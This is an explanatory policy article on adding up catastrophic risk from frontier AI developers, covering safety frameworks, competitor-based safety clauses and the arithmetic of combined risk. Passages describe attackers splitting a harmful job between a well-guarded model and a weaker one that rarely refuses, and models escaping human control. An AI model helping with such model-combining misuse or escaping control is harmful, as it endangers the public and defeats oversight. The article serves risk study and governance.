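# Adding Up AI Risk Across Developers Through Shared Registers, Government Assessments and Risk Budgets

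## What developers assess alone and what an aggregate account would add

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each decides for itself whether its models are safe enough to release. An *aggregate risk account* is any standing record or estimate of the combined risk from all these companies. Nobody has the job of keeping a complete one. Researchers and officials have proposed several versions, from a common list of incidents to a fixed total of risk that the companies would have to share, and a few pieces already exist.

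A *frontier developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most advanced AI models. Most of these companies have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding whether to go ahead with them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry.

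The frameworks address *catastrophic risk*, the chance of very large harm, but "very large" has no agreed size. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a figure of tens of billions of dollars in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. This makes it hard to calculate a total, because two developers could each put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand but mean events that differ tenfold in damage.

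### One release decision

Companies follow much the same steps after training a model with a strong grasp of chemistry.

Developers begin with threat modelling, a method that comes from cybersecurity and national security. Staff and outside experts start from a bad outcome, such as a small group of amateurs making a known chemical weapon, and map the steps that lead to it. They then identify which steps the group would fail at alone and where a chatbot could help it succeed. They can also start from what the model does well and work out what harm it might permit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

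The company then tests the model on tasks that matter for those routes. It may ask the model technical questions, measure how much better people perform with the model's help than without it, or hire red teams to try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.

Next it compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that the company has marked in advance as dangerous without extra protection. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where that proficiency could help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a threshold only approximates risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it mainly captures whether harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who might try to cause it, what they want and what other resources they can get, and capability tests don't measure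 these factors.

If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, or tighten security around the model's weights, the parameters that would let a thief run a copy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting a minimum strength of safeguard for each level of capability, given an acceptable level of risk. Under this framework, a company that can't reach the minimum should pause development until it can.

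Finally, the company applies a second threshold by judging whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is acceptable. It can then release the model to everyone, restrict it to some users, or hold it back. The published tests are vague. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" it. The result depends heavily on how those adverbs are interpreted by the company, which wants to sell the model.

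This need not be bad faith. British nuclear regulators can call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable partly because nuclear engineers have long records of how components fail. For frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that the numbers often come from consulting experts.

The decision covers only one company's model. The company has tested that model, judged its safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. If three rivals follow the same procedure in the same month, all four companies may conclude that the risk is acceptable, and each may be right. But nobody would have assessed whether the four models together are acceptable, and the chance that at least one of them contributes to a disaster is ordinarily higher than the chance for any one alone. Some developers do consider rivals' models, but only as a baseline,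 when they count just the marginal risk that their own model adds to what others already offer.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject a model's risks one at a time, and often either skip combining them into an overall verdict or don't say how they do it. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall if its other risks are acceptable. An aggregate account would therefore have to combine risks first across kinds of harm and then across companies, and developers have not worked out how to do the first of these.

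### The Seoul commitments and an early objection

An international text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, supports the practice of each company setting its own thresholds. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, which sixteen companies had accepted, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists all sixteen, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

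The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They would go ahead only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, leaves each company to write its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

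So each judgement covers one company's model. The definition of "frontier" narrows the scope further, because it includes only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. On a literal reading, a model can drop out of the commitments when newer models surpass it, even if millions of people still use it. Anyone adding up risk would want to keep counting that model.

Two other promises in the text involve more than a single company. The signatories agreed to work toward sharing information, and to give governments and other trusted bodies details that they can't safely publish. An aggregate account would need both the shared information and the unpublished details.

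Before the summit closed, governments went a little further. 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would make developers' judgements easier to compare, but they would not combine them into a total. Total risk can still grow with each new model, even if every model stays below the same threshold.

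Four months later, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected to this whole approach. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* examined version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which she regarded as the most comprehensive framework then public. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh objected that this definition covers only one model at a time, when several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together.

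She gave two ways this could happen. Attackers might combine models that are each safe alone. One can imagine them giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to a strong, well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one that rarely refuses. Or automation might spread through so many areas of life that the accumulated effect is catastrophic even though no single system is. She also noted that a developer who evaluates each model in isolation may put it in too low a risk class, because the evaluation misses how risks compound across systems.

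The last words of the definition, which require that the disaster wouldn't have occurred without the model, cause a further difficulty. If two companies' models could each have supplied the step that the attackers were missing, and the attackers used one of them, the attack would still have happened without that model, with the other in its place. Read strictly, the definition then covers neither model, and a catastrophe that AI made possible is attributed to neither company.

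Kasirzadeh's examples are also harder than the case of the four rivals, where each company carries a separate risk and the missing step is to add the risks together. When two companies' models are combined, the danger comes from the combination and appears in neither company's assessment, so adding up the assessments would miss it. Somebody would have to examine the models together. She suggested simulators of interacting models as one approach, but called them hypothetical and warned against relying on them as the only safeguard, since their results might not hold in the real world.

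Since then, developers have published more frameworks and revised existing ones, but the frameworks still do not serve this purpose. More organisations had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, but late that year *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by the research non-profit METR, still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks in detail. It found that a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, and that many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do.

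Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, now includes recommendations for the industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after a security breach involving one of its unreleased models, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies consider the rest of the industry more than they did in 2023, but Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the field as an unsolved problem in 2026.

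### Four forms of account

An aggregate account could take four forms, each suited to a different question. The differences are easiest to see in the earlier example of four rival developers, each with a model on the market that has strong chemistry skills.

A *shared risk register* would pool entries from every developer to show what has gone wrong, or could, and whether the cases have anything in common. Registers are ordinary tools of risk management, in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified, along with its assumptions and methods, and tracks changes between versions. A shared one might reveal, for instance, that three of the four rivals rely on the same contractor to filter dangerous requests, so that one flaw in the filter would expose three models at once. No company can see such a *common cause* from its own records. An industry body, a regulator or an independent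 organisation could hold the register.

As of late 2026, only parts of a shared register exist. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor record harms, but Ziosi and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and the collections aren't coordinated. California and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to public authorities. Developers can also warn one another voluntarily through forums. A single register that covers every developer and includes risks that have not yet led to incidents has only been proposed.

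A *government assessment of combined capability* would estimate what a hostile group, or a set of AI systems acting together, could do with everything now available. For the four rivals, this means testing what an attacker could achieve with accounts at all four companies. This form comes closest to addressing Kasirzadeh's objection. The work would naturally fall to a *safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes already test models from particular developers, and their results could be used in a combined assessment. An official estimate of what all the models could do together is so far only a recommendation.

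Assessments go out of date because AI models change after release. Users connect them to new tools or give them more computing time for each answer, and within months a model can gain abilities it lacked before. *Continuous monitoring* would track whether the combined risk is rising and what has changed since the last assessment. For example, it would show if two of the four rivals loosened their filters in the same week. A safety institute could do this too, if it had a steady supply of data on where models are used, what people do with them and what harm results.

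Anthropic and OpenAI have released anonymised summaries of how people use their models, but Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure overall as limited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks each developer to monitor its own models after release. As of late 2026, companies therefore mostly monitor themselves, and there is no ongoing assessment across companies.

A *risk budget* would cap the total risk and divide it among developers, which would determine how much more each could add. If the four rivals had used up the total, a fifth company could not release a comparable model until one of them reduced its risk. Only a body with authority over all the developers could administer such a budget, which in practice means a regulator or a group of governments.

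No such budget is in force. The nearest idea in the frontier AI literature is what Campos and colleagues call *risk tolerance*, the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process. They compare this with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The comparison is imperfect because a limit per flight hour lets the expected number of accidents rise with traffic, whereas a budget would cap the total.

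Dividing a risk budget among companies is the harder step. Campos and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If each of the four rivals adopted that limit for itself, all four could comply and the public could still face a chance well over 10%. A budget would have to assign each company a share of the 10%, and somebody would have to check that each company estimated its share honestly and in the same units as the others. That checking depends on the kind of records and measurements the other three forms would supply, so a budget is probably the last of the four forms that anyone could make work.

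## How separate developers' risks add up

If four companies each hold their yearly chance of causing a disaster to 10%, the public faces a yearly chance of between 10% and 40%, depending on how the four risks are connected.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Let n be the number of developers, and let pᵢ be the chance that developer i's models cause a catastrophe within a year. Since real frameworks define "catastrophe" differently, take it here to be a single event that kills at least 1,000 people. The chance that developer i gets through the year without one is 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, so that a disaster at one company makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that everyone gets through is the product of these terms. Subtracting that product from one gives the chance of at least one catastrophe:

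P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If six hypothetical developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.85%. Adding the six risks gives 6%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Over ten years, if nothing changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, even though each developer has a 90% chance of not causing one.

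### Shared faults

Frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so it is doubtful that their risks are independent. Without independence, the formula no longer gives a single answer, but the total is still at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of the risks. For the six developers, that is between 1% and 6% a year.

The total risk is 1% if a single fault causes all six risks, so that either every developer fails or none does. It is 6% if two catastrophes never happen in the same year, perhaps because governments shut down the whole industry after the first. In both cases the expected number of catastrophes, counting one for each developer that fails, is 0.06 a year, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected.

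| How the six risks are connected | At least one catastrophe in a year | Two or more in a year | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault behind all of them | 1% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Half from a shared fault, half separate | 3.5% | 0.54% | 0.06 |
| Independent | 5.85% | 0.15% | 0.06 |
| Never two in the same year | 6% | 0% | 0.06 |

The half-and-half case assumes a 0.5% chance of a fault that affects all six developers, plus about a 0.5% chance for each developer from its own faults. The shared fault could be a flaw in a contractor's filter, as in the earlier example, or a weakness in a training technique they all use.

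A common cause makes years with any failure rarer but more severe. If the risks are independent, two or more developers fail in the same year about once in 700 years. If half of each developer's risk comes from a common cause, this happens about once in 190 years. In nearly all of those years all six fail together, which is when hospitals and emergency services would be least able to cope.

A shared fault also calls for a different remedy. Repairing it halves the risk at all six companies, whereas closing one company leaves it in place at the other five. The repair halves the expected number of catastrophes but lowers the chance of at least one only from 3.5% to 3.0%. An aggregate account should report both numbers, because the second alone would understate the benefit of the repair.

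Developers' risks can also be linked by shared ignorance. If the danger comes from not knowing whether the technology itself is safe, their risks are more like a single coin toss than separate ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this point in a footnote.

Shared uncertainty matters a great deal over time. Suppose all six developers use the same approach, which has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each developer has a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, so each would put its own risk at 1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 10%, because a catastrophe would be almost certain if the approach were dangerous and would not happen if it were harmless. The formula gives 45% because it treats the risks as independent. A year without a catastrophe at any of the six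 would lower the chance that the approach is dangerous from 10% to below 6%.

### One reactor and the whole fleet

Nuclear engineers have long done this kind of sum. They estimate how often an accident would melt or damage a reactor's core per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Calculated frequencies usually fall between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, according to *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents.

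Those frequencies are low for one plant, but across 388 reactors, the number in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), they imply a core melt somewhere in the world every 26 years at the upper frequency and every 258 years at the lower one. The paper, which looks at accidents by cost, estimates a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as the 2011 Fukushima disaster every 60 to 150 years. Spread evenly across the reactors, that is a chance of between one in 34,000 and one in 84,000 per reactor-year. An operator could reasonably describe that risk as remote, even though the world would have an even chance of such an accident within a lifetime or two.

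The historical record suggests that the calculated frequencies are too low. *General Conclusions* counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in about 1,300, which is 10 to 100 times the calculated rate. But at that rate, 388 reactors would produce a core melt every three or four years, and there has been none since Fukushima.

The count also depends on which accidents are included. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists only three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years. One is Fukushima, where a common cause, an earthquake and tsunami, wrecked three reactors together. If three reactors each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, all three would melt down in the same year about once in a trillion years.

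Even the mature nuclear industry struggles to produce risk estimates that can be meaningfully added together. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with the Callaway plant in Missouri, which has the same standardised design. Some events at Callaway were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than the same events at Wolf Creek. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the sites, but much of it probably comes from differences in how the analysts worked. A total for all plants built from such estimates would mix differences in risk with differences in method.

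The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was wary of its own averages for similar reasons. In 1990 it answered a letter about a proposed figure for the likelihood of a severe core melt in the next decade. According to a summary released later (NRC, 2024), the Commission urged "considerable caution" in relying on averages from estimates it had submitted in 1985.

A risk limit on one frontier AI developer protects people only in part, because the same people are exposed to all six developers at once. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. Nuclear risk is more local. US nuclear regulators set one limit for the risk to people living within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Most of those people live near only one plant, so a limit for that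 plant covers most of the risk they face from nuclear power.

### An attacker with a choice of models

The formula treats each developer as a separate source of danger. This describes misuse poorly, because the danger there starts with people who can choose among the developers' models.

Suppose all six developers are assessing the same threat, a group that wants to make a chemical weapon but lacks some of the knowledge. Each developer estimates a 5% chance that such a group makes a serious attempt this year and a 20% chance that the developer's own model would supply the missing knowledge. Each assumes that the attack would then succeed. Multiplying the two chances gives 1%, the same as in the earlier assessments, so the formula again gives 5.85%.

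That answer is impossible because the total can't exceed 5%, the chance that a group exists at all. The six companies have each counted the same group.

The true figure depends on how many models the group tries and whether their safeguards fail independently. If the group tries one model and gives up, the risk is 1%. If it tries all six and their safeguards fail independently, it has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of getting help from at least one, and the risk is 3.7%. If one trick defeats either every model or none, the risk is 1% however many models the group tries.

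Now suppose that one developer loosens its safeguards, so that its model helps 60% of the time, and that the group learns of this and goes straight to that model. The total triples from 1% to 3%, although the average of the six developers' own figures rises only from 1% to 1.3%. Even if the other five made their safeguards perfect, the total would stay at 3%. The risk from an informed attacker depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to help, so an average understates it.

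Some safety frameworks use a version of this reasoning to let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. But GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes ways this could raise the total risk.

The example assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and use only that one. Real attackers may not know, which lowers the total a little. They may also combine models, as Kasirzadeh warned, which could raise the total above what any single developer's assessment would suggest. It therefore makes sense to base estimates of misuse risk on what an attacker could get from all the models on the market.

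### A race that one system decides

Adding developers' risks together also fails when the first system to reach some level of ability determines the outcome for everyone. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave a deliberately simple example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having aligned its system by then, meaning that it would not kill everyone. The first system built determines the outcome, and if it is aligned, it prevents dangerous systems from following.

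If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, so the chance of catastrophe is 99.2% × 90%, or 89.28%. If one developer withdraws, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 96%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 86.4%, a drop of less than three percentage points.

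Most of the risk comes from the first developer, which alone would bring a 72% chance of catastrophe. Adding three separate risks of 72% gives 216%, which is impossible as a probability. The formula for independent risks gives 98%, which is still too high because it counts cases the example rules out, where the first system is safe and a later one kills everyone.

The case also shows that adding up marginal risks can greatly understate the total. Each developer could truthfully report that it adds 2.88 points, given that the other two are present. The three reports would total 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the actual risk.

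The result depends on the assumptions that the developers' chances of success are independent, that each is equally likely to come first, and that the winner can stop the others. It also depends on every developer taking the same care however many rivals it has, and on the remaining companies never agreeing to wait. The commenter acknowledged that the example leaves out both coordination and the greater temptation to break an agreement as the number of parties grows.

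The result changes if competition makes developers less careful. If a third competitor made everyone hurry, so that the chance of alignment fell from 10% to 5%, the risk with three developers would be about 94%. One withdrawal would then reduce the risk by nearly eight points instead of three. If all three agreed to slow down and spent the extra time on alignment, they could reduce it far more than any single withdrawal would. If the chance of alignment rose to 50%, for example, the risk would be about 50% even with all three still competing.

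The post's author accepted that the original analysis was too simple and replied that simple addition works better when the risks are smaller. If each developer had only a 1% chance of reaching the dangerous level, with everything else unchanged, the total risk would be 2.7% with three developers and 1.8% with two. One withdrawal would then remove about a third of the risk, which is what simple addition would give. How much one company reduces the total risk by withdrawing therefore depends on how likely its rivals are to reach the dangerous level anyway, and developers and their critics disagree sharply about that.

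### Why published thresholds do not add up

All these calculations need a probability for each developer, and current safety frameworks don't supply one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five developers' frameworks as they stood in early 2025. It found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or gave a method for estimating the probability of its risks.

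The frameworks mostly contain capability thresholds, which don't provide risk estimates that can be added together. Two developers could both have models at Meta's "PhD level proficiency in biology", but one model could be ten times more likely to lead to a catastrophe because it is open to anyone, while the other is restricted to vetted laboratories.

Risk ratings in words cause a similar problem because they cannot be added. If six companies each proceed only when their risk is "low", the total might be low or alarming, depending on what each company meant. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk estimates but leaves the format open. A developer may give a score such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of probability and of damage in euros. Only the ranges could go into the formula, and only if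 the other developers used the same ranges for the same kind of harm.

Legal definitions of catastrophic risk put numbers on severity but not on probability. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so a developer with a one in 1,000 chance of one each year falls into the same legal category as a developer with a one in ten chance.

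A *risk threshold* in the strict sense sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should define such thresholds now but should not base release decisions on them alone. A company would first set its risk threshold, then use threat modelling to work out the capability level at which a model without safeguards would exceed it. Day-to-day decisions would still rest mainly on capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably.

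Their reasons for caution apply more strongly to a total across developers. Data on past incidents is scarce, and a threshold gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to break a scenario into steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, and ask separate assessors about each, so that nobody can steer the final figure. Companies also know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Each company therefore has to guess at what governments know, and companies may guess differently.

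Comparing thresholds also requires knowing what each one covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where the regulator used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, which is close to the old combined total of 90 in a million. A threshold that covers only part of the total risk has to be stricter, so a limit for one developer should be stricter than a limit for the industry, and it should tighten as more developers join.

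The period that a risk estimate covers matters in the same way. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the business cycle, but point out that making a biological weapon may take several years and so could fall outside a twelve-month estimate.

Combining different kinds of harm is hard even within one company. According to Ziosi and colleagues, traditional risk management offers several methods, from weighted sums to models of how risks affect each other. Some let a company accept more of one risk if it has cut another by at least as much. There is little research on whether any of these methods suits frontier AI, whose risks include financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, damage to public trust and violations of rights. These harms may have no common unit, and combining them always loses information. An industry-wide account could avoid part of this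 problem by keeping a separate total for each kind of harm that can be counted, such as expected deaths, and describing the rest in words.

### What an uncertain total is good for

Collman and colleagues doubt that developers could defend low risk estimates. They were writing in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers disaster the most likely result of building superintelligence. They suspect that an honest accounting would show an unacceptable level of risk, and that companies avoid numbers partly for this reason. They also think that lists of foreseeable dangers leave out unforeseen ones. They want companies to estimate the chances that they have overlooked a dangerous ability, that their tests missed one, and that their safeguards will fail.

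If they are right, the 1% in the examples above is too low, and so is every total calculated from it. Readers can accept the narrower point about omissions without sharing their view of superintelligence. Developers' frameworks cover much the same few domains, so a danger missing from one list is probably missing from most of them, and adding six such lists together would not fill the gap.

Yet Collman and colleagues want more numbers, including guesses. They argue that an estimate made in poor conditions should come with wide uncertainty, and that publishing it lets others criticise it and the company improve it. This seems right to me only if the combined total also reflects the uncertainty in each estimate.

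If each of the six developers puts its risk between 0.1% and 2% a year, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12% a year, allowing for possible connections between the risks. A single figure from the middle of that range would overstate how precisely the total is known.

Even a range this wide can expose a contradiction that no single developer's estimate could reveal. Suppose each of the six developers claims a risk of no more than 0.1% a year. Their combined risk then can't exceed 0.6%, however the individual risks are connected. If outside forecasters put the industry's risk at 3%, either at least one of the estimates is wrong or the difference comes from dangers that no developer assessed, such as attackers combining several companies' models.

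A rough total can also show whether risk is rising or falling. If the same people use the same method every year, a steady bias will distort the total much more than the trend, so a doubling would deserve attention even if the first estimate was a guess.

Adding up the risks can also show which missing fact matters most. With six developers at 1% risk each, lowering one developer's estimate from 1% to 0.8% would change the total by at most 0.2 percentage points, but finding out whether all six depend on the same safeguard could change it by nearly five points.

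## Why measuring risk against competitors hides the total

The sums so far have treated each developer's figure as an *absolute risk*, the total risk associated with its models, regardless of what others have released. Developers often estimate *marginal risk* instead, the amount a model adds to some baseline.

Suppose a group of would-be chemical attackers has a 1% chance of succeeding this year with help from a model already on sale. A second company then releases a model that would help them just as much. Taken alone, the new model carries an absolute risk of 1%, but its marginal risk is close to zero because the group could already get the same help.

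### Four baselines

GovAI lists four baselines a developer might use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

Suppose a new model scores 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, 10 points above human specialists, 50 above the best model of 2023, five above the company's previous model and level with a rival's current model. The company could truthfully report any of these comparisons. A test score isn't a risk, but the company has the same choice of comparison when it turns scores into a judgement about danger.

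A baseline based on human performance or a past date stays roughly fixed. One based on the company's previous model rises with every release, and one based on a rival's model can change without the company doing anything.

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This comparison sets a minimum level of safety, whereas some frontier AI developers treat comparison with competitors as a possible reason to do less. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. Its nearest parallel is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

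### The clauses in the frameworks

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. GovAI found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models.

OpenAI has one of the most explicit clauses about competitors. By default, its *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. But OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

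OpenAI was still using that version in September 2026, when it applied it to its Astra model in *Path to Astra*. The company had already announced that it was rewriting the framework, but the posts on its *Safety* news page from early October to 9 November included no replacement.

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

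Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, built the policy around this exception. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level. It now promises what it expects to achieve regardless of what others do, and recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 keeps this division.

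An appendix to version 3.4 covers *highly capable* models, those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if it has to. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a third case, arguably the most dangerous, where a rival has caught up and can't show that its model is safe, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

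These provisions may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by the models it expects rather than those it has. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Other developers make the comparison part of how they define danger. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so two models that could each enable the same attack might both stay below it. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Amazon looks for "uplift" beyond existing tools. Google DeepMind removed a line that made its whole protocol depend on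 what others adopt, but its September 2025 version still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

### Eight releases that all comply

Suppose all models together create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and every developer considers a release acceptable if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. If the first release adds the full 10%, the total rises to 1.10%. The next developer measures from that new total, so another 10% increase brings it to 1.21%.

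| Release | Total risk a year | Rise the developer measures | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 6 | 1.77% | 10% | 77% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |

After eight releases the risk is 1.1⁸, or 2.14, times what it was, even though every decision complied with the rule. Six developers with two major releases a year each would reach that level in eight months. The increases also grow, from 0.10 percentage points for the first release to 0.19 for the eighth, because each developer adds 10% to a higher risk.

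The 10% is an assumption, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined its test with a number. OpenAI's test is whether the risk rises "meaningfully", and Anthropic's earlier test was whether the increase would be "small". Eight releases multiply the risk by 1.48 if each raises it by 5%, and by 4.3 if each raises it by 20%.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and GovAI compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. Any one company would find it hard to notice. If a developer can only estimate its risk as somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, as in the earlier example, a rise of a tenth is too small to detect.

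The 2.14 is the most the rule permits. The actual total could be lower, because developers may use less than their allowance, withdraw old models, repair safeguards or release tools that help defenders.

Standards can also fall quickly if developers lower their safeguards to keep up with one careless rival, which GovAI calls a race to the bottom. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this by itself. A company that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests could drop to 51 and still do better than a rival that blocks 50. The separate condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully would stop that drop, but the company judges for itself whether it meets the condition.

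### The case for looking at competitors

Absolute risk is hard to quantify, but developers can often compare the risks of two models without knowing the probability of harm from either. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the world's dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline fixed in 2023 gradually becomes outdated.

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one developer pauses while others train and release models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The race example above supports this, since one withdrawal out of three barely lowered the risk. A pause would also do little to stop an informed attacker, who would go straight to the capable model with the weakest protections.

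The change still divided people who follow the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had pushed for the change wrote that the policy had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The writer accepted, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

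The collective-action argument justifies weaker safeguards only where matching a rival's safeguards leaves total risk unchanged. For misuse, GovAI lists three conditions for this: attackers know about the rival's weaker model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both models together. GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much the first condition matters. There is a 5% chance that a group attempts an attack. A little-known model would help it 60% of the time, and a famous one 20% of the time. If the group is equally likely to use either, the risk is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the famous model's developer weakens its protections to match its rival's, the risk rises to 3%. If its model would help 50% of the time instead, the risk is 2.75%, more than a third higher than before, even though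 the developer is still slightly more protective than its rival.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. The harm from bad health advice and the damage to users' mental health grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company harms more people. Risk also adds up when models could escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could double the risk, and GovAI warns that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

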